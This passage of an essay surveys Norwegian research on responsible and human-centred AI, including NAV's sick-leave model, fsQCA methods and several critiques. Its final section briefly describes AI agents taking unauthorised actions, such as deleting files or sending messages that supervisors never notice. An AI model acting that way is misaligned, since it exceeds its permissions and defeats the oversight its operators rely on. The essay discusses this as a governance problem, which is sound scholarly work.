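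NAV's involvement gave the researchers a real problem and access to the people who deal with it. It also brought them close to the organisation whose plans they were studying. Arve Haug, the NAV adviser who praises the collaboration in the university's article, had already written a 2022 study of government chatbots with Vassilakopoulou, Pappas and another co-author. Still, Schmager advises public bodies to define their problem before deciding whether AI is the right tool.

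### Principles inside organisations

Akbarighatar's work with Pappas and Vassilakopoulou is about the people who are supposed to put responsible AI into practice. In 2023 they interviewed experts about responsible AI practices and reviewed research on maturity models, which organisations use to judge how developed their practices are.

They then worked with Sandeep Purao to study practitioners' views. In *Responsible AI Principles*, Akbarighatar, Pappas and colleagues (2024) report that practitioners rated some principles higher than others, and saw the higher-rated ones as better aligned with their organisation and more fully implemented. The researchers suggest that organisations may struggle with the lower-rated ones because expertise varies, resources are limited and textbook principles are hard to turn into algorithms.

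The pattern might mean that organisations act on what their staff value. But people may come to value whatever their employer already does, or may rate a familiar principle highly on every question. Evidence from the systems themselves would help researchers tell these explanations apart. For example, they could check whether a company that claims to value fairness has tested its models for it.

In 2025 the same four researchers published "Enacting Responsible AI", a configurational analysis of AI principles in practice, in *Information Systems Frontiers*. Configurational analysis looks at conditions in combination, while an ordinary regression usually estimates what each condition adds when the others stay the same. The method suits responsible AI because explanations, for example, help little where nobody has the authority to act on them.

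Pappas specialises in fsQCA, a configurational method, and published guidelines on it with Arch Woodside in 2021. A researcher using fsQCA first gives each case a score from 0 (no membership) to 1 (full membership) for how far it belongs to a set, such as "companies with clear accountability", a step called calibration. If a company scores 0.9 for explainable systems and 0.8 for clear accountability, its score for the combination is the lower of the two, 0.8.

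The researcher then checks whether cases that have the combination also have the outcome. The measure for this is consistency, where x is a case's score for the combination and y its score for the outcome:

consistency = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of x

In an invented example, three companies score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for the combination and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for the outcome, say responsible use of AI. The smaller scores in each pair are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.6. The combination scores add up to 1.7, so consistency is 1.6/1.7, or 0.94. Only the second company counts against the claim, because its combination score is slightly higher than its outcome score. Researchers commonly look for a consistency of at least 0.8.

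A second measure, coverage, divides the same 1.6 by the sum of the outcome scores, 1.8. This gives 0.89, the share of the outcome that the combination accounts for. Several combinations can pass the test, so fsQCA can show that organisations reach the same outcome in different ways.

High consistency does not prove that the combination causes the outcome. The result also depends on calibration, since a researcher who sets a lower threshold for "clear accountability" will get different scores. If one manager reports both the conditions and the outcome, high consistency may show only that the manager's opinions agree with each other.

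In another 2025 paper, "Responsible AI in Action", Akbarighatar, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou compare the perspectives of AI developers with those of C-level managers, such as chief executives. The executives can promise fairness and set the budget for it, while the developers know which tests they have run. If the two groups disagree about whether a principle is in place, an auditor would know to check that principle first. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both groups might overlook a harm that only people outside the company experience.

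### Attitudes, performance and effects on society

Most of these studies measure what people think of AI or of their own organisation's practices. Another 2022 study of government chatbots, by Ingvild Tisland, Pappas and two other co-authors, examined satisfaction and use. Both matter to an agency because citizens can force it to abandon a system they reject, but people may be satisfied with a service that treats others badly.

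In a 2024 article, Samuel Fosso Wamba, Maciel Queiroz, Pappas and Yulia Sullivan relate a company's AI capability to its commercial performance. They propose that AI capability improves performance partly by encouraging a data-driven culture, in which people base decisions on data. They describe this as a sustainable development perspective. Better performance may help to pay for cleaner production or better jobs, but a company can also perform well in ways that harm workers or the environment, so a study would have to measure social and environmental effects separately.

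None of these studies measures whether AI has made society fairer or reduced environmental damage, although the editorials of 2021 to 2023 set such goals. It would have been too early to try in the sick-leave project, because the model had not launched when the interviews took place. If NAV did introduce it, researchers could compare offices with and without it. They could find out whether caseworkers spent the time they saved on harder cases, whether people missed meetings they needed, and whether the predictions were less accurate for some groups. These results would bear more directly on the public interest than further questions about comfort.

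In a 2026 article in the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems*, Grøder, Schmager, Elena Parmiggiani, Vassilakopoulou, Pappas and Sofia Papavlasopoulou examine how experiential learning, in which students learn by working on a problem and reflecting on what they did, affects the teaching of responsible AI. The same six people had published a design for such a course in 2022. That January, Papavlasopoulou also taught the NTNU course in which students designed ways to explain welfare AI to citizens. According to AI4Users, the course combined that task with written and oral reflection and teamwork exercises. Before students leave, a teacher can assess whether a course like this has affected their knowledge and confidence, but researchers would have to follow graduates into their jobs to find out whether it affects how they build systems.

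## 2023 to 2026: what critics say this framing leaves out

One group of critics cites Pappas's 2023 editorial directly. Others criticise responsible AI, human-centred AI or IS research in general, and their objections apply to Pappas only where his work has the faults they describe.

### Whether social aims are enough

In *Responsibility of/in digital transformation*, published three months after the editorial on responsible digital transformation, Zimmer, Järveläinen and colleagues (2023) cited the editorial among recent works that treat digital transformation as a way to improve society or the environment. They then asked whether aiming at something other than profit makes a transformation responsible. They included their own papers in the same group, so they were questioning their own line of research and not singling Pappas out.

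Critics start from the word "responsible", which they take to mean able, or obliged, to reply. Anyone who calls a transformation responsible should therefore be able to say who replies to whom, and about what. They argue that in most research on digital transformation, companies reply to shareholders. Researchers define transformation as a process meant to improve an organisation, then measure the improvement by revenue, new customers or new digital ventures, so in practice they equate success with success in the market.

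Zimmer and colleagues object that sales show a technology's value to the company's owners but little about its effect on anyone else. Once many firms adopt and adapt a technology, the results are hard to foresee or steer. Products that sell well can still lead to stress among employees, electronic waste and greenhouse gas emissions.

Their alternative separates the responsibility *of* a transformation, which concerns its outcomes, from responsibility *in* it, which concerns the process. For NAV's sick-leave model, the outcome would include whether people on sick leave get the meetings they need. The process would include who had a say in the design and whether NAV could change course. NAV could meet either responsibility without the other, for example by consulting everybody and still launching a harmful tool.

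Zimmer and colleagues want to judge outcomes against a standard with democratic or legal legitimacy, and they propose the SDGs and the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A company that picked its own values could pick ones it already meets. It also couldn't survey everyone its technology might affect, including non-users and future employees, so it needs an existing standard.

The SDGs are a firmer test than shared value, but still a loose one. Not all the governments that agreed on them were democratic. There are 17 goals, so most projects can claim to serve at least one, and a project that serves one goal may harm another, as when a new factory creates jobs but raises emissions. Zimmer and colleagues concede that people who agree on principles may still disagree about how to act on them or whether a project has succeeded.

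They want the people involved to set criteria, check results against them regularly and agree on countermeasures when the results fall short, because an outcome that looks responsible at first may not stay that way. They also want people to choose the technology that conflicts least with the agreed values, and to be open about the trade-off. An environmental charity, for instance, adds to emissions when it uses digital technology to campaign against climate change. Ibitoye (2025) similarly argues in *Rethinking Responsible AI* that the prevailing responsible AI frameworks treat responsibility as a static compliance exercise.

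Pappas's editorials contain part of an answer. He and his co-authors appealed to the SDGs in both 2021 and 2022, and in 2022 they also called for audits and introduced Koniakou's case for binding human rights duties. In 2023 they asked public bodies, civil society and individuals to help develop business models, which adds to the people a company might have to answer to. But the editorials treat the SDGs as goals for AI to serve, not as criteria that a project could fail. They also rely on new business models, which usually last only if they make money, so the objection about markets still applies. The group's later studies of citizens and caseworkers deal mostly with the process and very little with outcomes.

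Electricity use is a good test of the sustainability claim. The 2023 editorial's call for sustainable ICT may not be enough when the problem is a company's total use. If a company cuts the energy its model needs per query by 20% and its customers then send twice as many queries, it can report a greener system while using 60% more electricity. Electricity use is not the same as emissions, and AI may save energy elsewhere, but someone would have to measure both the emissions and the savings before calling the transformation sustainable.

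### Starting from the system instead of the principles

Mikalef, who co-wrote the 2023 editorial, later helped to challenge the idea of responsible AI in IS research. In May 2025, Mikalef, Benlian and colleagues published *Responsible AI starts with the artifact*, an editorial in the *European Journal of Information Systems*. Their co-author Kieran Conboy had edited the journal's dark-side special issue with Mikalef. The 2025 editorial begins with the large number of AI papers the journal had received in recent years, many of them concerned in some way with responsibility.

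According to published reading notes on *Responsible AI Starts with the Artifact*, the four editors object to a "principles-first approach", in which researchers start with principles such as fairness, transparency and inclusiveness, then ask AI systems to conform to them. Current systems are inscrutable, they learn, and they act with some autonomy. The editors consider these characteristics "antithetical to some of the key principles of responsible AI". They want researchers to start from the properties of the AI artifact, which may predict, generate content or act as an agent.

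Such conflicts might arise over explanation, auditing and supervision. An agency cannot fully explain a decision to a claimant if nobody understands how the model reached it. An audit may soon be out of date if the model keeps learning afterwards. Supervisors also see less of what a system does as it does more by itself.

A principle such as human oversight would also require quite different arrangements for different types of artifact. NAV's model gives a caseworker one prediction, which the caseworker can ignore. A chatbot may tell a claimant something false in a conversation that no caseworker reads, and an AI agent might close the case.

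The criticism seems to apply most directly to Mikalef and Conboy's own 2022 work, in which they and their co-editors organised a research agenda around eight principles. It also applies to some of Pappas's work. He and Akbarighatar asked practitioners to rate principles, but an organisation can rate transparency highly while using a model that nobody can interpret. The criticism applies less to the definition by Vassilakopoulou and her co-authors, which begins with what people do.

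According to the reading notes, the editorial has no empirical evidence or worked example, and the choice between principles and artifact may be a false one. The second point is persuasive, because a model's inscrutability matters only if somebody is owed an explanation, and the claim that somebody is owed one is a principle. Researchers would do well to study the artifact before they write guidelines, because it can show which principles will be hard to satisfy.

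### Which humans?

In *Which Humans?*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) ask which people "human-centred" AI puts at the centre, a question the phrase leaves open. They support human-centred AI, but they think developers have focused too much on systems and too little on the people affected, so that benefits and harms have fallen unevenly. For example, police forces adopted facial recognition software that an officer might have found helpful and easy to use, but it often performed poorly on brown and Black faces, which led to wrongful arrests.

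The humans in question may be AI developers, who have historically not been representative of the population. Mihalcea and colleagues want more kinds of people to enter computing, and want developers to involve the people a system affects. In child welfare, where some agencies use algorithms to help decide where a child should live, that means caseworkers, foster families and the young people themselves. These people should take part before anyone decides that AI is the solution. Mihalcea and colleagues also want governments to require regular audits of social effects, and funders to look for community-led projects.

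Mihalcea and colleagues admit that participation brings problems. People's values may conflict, and a design that suits one community may not suit a company that wants to sell the same product everywhere. Outsiders often cannot check whether training data leave a group out, because the data are proprietary. They also do not assume that equal representation always helps a group. If a minority appears more often in facial recognition training data, for instance, its members may suffer fewer mistaken arrests, but the police can also track them more easily.

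Pappas's group answers this objection better than the editorials do. It specifies which humans it means: people chosen to reflect those on sick leave in Norway, and the caseworkers who deal with them. Schmager sets out separate principles for citizens and employees, recognising that their needs differ. A designer would still have to decide what to do when a claimant wants strict consistency and a caseworker wants discretion.

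The studies also leave people out, since 20 interviews are too few to show how any minority regards the model. Participants commented on a tool that NAV had already developed, whereas Mihalcea and colleagues would like people to be involved earlier. The objection applies more strongly to the call for shared value, since a benefit to "society as a whole" can coexist with a loss to people who had no say.

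### Unclear terms and technical fixes

Researchers also disagree about what "responsible AI" means. In *Unravelling Responsible AI*, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2025) carried out an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They searched four databases for work published between 2013 and May 2024 and found 555 papers after removing duplicates, of which they read 25 in full and kept 12. Five of the 12 did not define responsible AI, although all 12 were written as if readers would know what it was.

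Some authors used "responsible AI" as a synonym for ethical or trustworthy AI, while others treated it as part of one of these or as a broader category covering both. "Responsibility" could mean accountability, a company's social commitments or a student's sensible use of a chatbot. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also noticed that researchers keep producing frameworks for responsible AI, yet still ask for ones that people can use.

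The twelve reviews are a small, mixed sample, covering subjects such as dentistry, auditing and teaching AI to children. None is by Pappas, so the finding describes the wider literature. Vassilakopoulou and her co-authors criticised vague definitions in 2022 and supplied a better one, but the terms overlap in the Norwegian work too. Their definition of responsible AI includes being human-centred, and Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou later included ethics among the values of human-centred AI. If each idea contains part of the other, a manager may reasonably ask what would count as one but not the other.

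In response to the complaint about practical use, the group can point to its design principles and its work on maturity models. The University of Agder also lists a 2024 paper in which Wang, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou propose a framework for putting algorithmic fairness into practice. Such work responds to the complaint but also adds to the many existing frameworks. It would help most to have evidence that an organisation used one of them and treated people better as a result. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues likewise call for more empirical evidence of how AI affects society over time.

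One response to vagueness is to rely on what engineers can measure. Software toolkits from IBM and Microsoft, for example, help developers find bias in data and examine their models. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, argues that such remedies are too narrow on their own. Ruster identifies four common barriers from the academic literature: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of development into modules and supply chains, and organisational culture.

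Ruster then compares these barriers with four places where someone might intervene: the purpose of a system, the rules and incentives around it, the processes that provide feedback, and the parameters of the algorithm. The barriers occur in all four places, but technical remedies do not reach all of them. For instance, a toolkit may show a developer that a model makes more mistakes about women without giving that developer the power to delay the launch.

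Ruster cites a study of large American firms in the 1990s, which found that most had adopted ethics policies but differed widely in whether they put them into practice. Many of the policies were largely symbolic. A company could treat a responsible AI framework the same way.

This argument supports the sociotechnical approach that Pappas shares, and Ruster's definition of responsible AI draws on the one by Vassilakopoulou and her co-authors. However, the argument is a synthesis of other people's research, and a mismatch between barriers and technical remedies does not prove that changing an organisation's culture works better. Ruster wants sociotechnical remedies alongside technical ones, which seems right because a manager with authority to stop a biased model still needs a test that detects the bias.

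### When the model itself misbehaves

Most of the harms in the editorials begin with people who chose unsuitable data, bought the wrong software or assigned nobody to check it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also do things nobody asked for. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, include unauthorised actions by agents among the harms that AI safety researchers call the alignment problem. They argue that developers cannot list every use and output of a general-purpose model, and so cannot bring it to a final state of full alignment.

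Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles on it and found that researchers often use the term imprecisely. They regard alignment as a continuing process between people and autonomous agents, which would mean that a company could not complete it before launch.

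Pappas and Vassilakopoulou have written about value alignment themselves, in a 33-page chapter titled "Human Value Alignment in AI", published in 2025 in the *Handbook of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter's title and placement suggest that they regard alignment as part of human-centred AI, but don't show how they would achieve it.

Wei Xu, the handbook's editor, writes in its introductory chapter, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), that current frameworks for ethics and value alignment often lack mature ways of turning principles such as fairness into design. Xu also describes a dispute relevant to Pappas's interest in partnerships between people and AI. Shneiderman, whose definition of human-centred AI the Norwegian group draws on, argues that treating AI as a teammate may weaken human oversight and control. Xu accepts collaboration as long as people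 keep the leading role and ultimate authority.

That condition is sensible but hard to meet. Authority to overrule a system is useful only if the person who has it can see what the system is doing and has time to respond. If an agent deletes a file or sends a message that nobody notices, the supervisor won't know to intervene. The Norwegian group has mainly studied attitudes and organisational practices, and an interview with a caseworker would not reveal behaviour that the caseworker never saw. The 2022 definition of responsible AI covers the development of AI, including testing and training models, but somebody else would have to supply the methods for that work.

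*AI Alignment as Infrastructuring* (Kotsialos and Vassilakopoulou, 2025), a conference paper that Pappas did not co-write, gives some idea of how one of his closest collaborators approaches those methods. It discusses inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with examples of human behaviour and infers the reward that would explain them, to find out what people prefer.

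Kotsialos and Vassilakopoulou worry that this turns alignment into an optimisation problem and overlooks how people dispute and revise their values. In health care, equity, privacy and efficiency often conflict. Suppose nurses on a short-staffed ward discharge patients early. A system that learned from them might infer that they value speed, when they had no choice. The two researchers want to combine technical methods with continuing negotiation and governance. Negotiation can help a hospital decide what it wants from a model, but engineers still have to make the model behave that way.

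Groups of agents are even harder to govern. An article on AIhub, a website about AI, argues that ethics frameworks designed for individual models cannot govern the behaviour that emerges when agents interact. Its author calls the result an "accountability vacuum" and wants practitioners to act before harm occurs.

Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent places an order with a supplier's AI sales agent, and a misunderstanding between the two leaves the hospital short of medicine. Each model might pass its own tests, and each organisation could blame the other. Deciding in advance who is responsible for the combined result is an organisational problem of the kind IS researchers study. But an agreement about blame would not prevent the misunderstanding, so engineers would also have to test the agents together.
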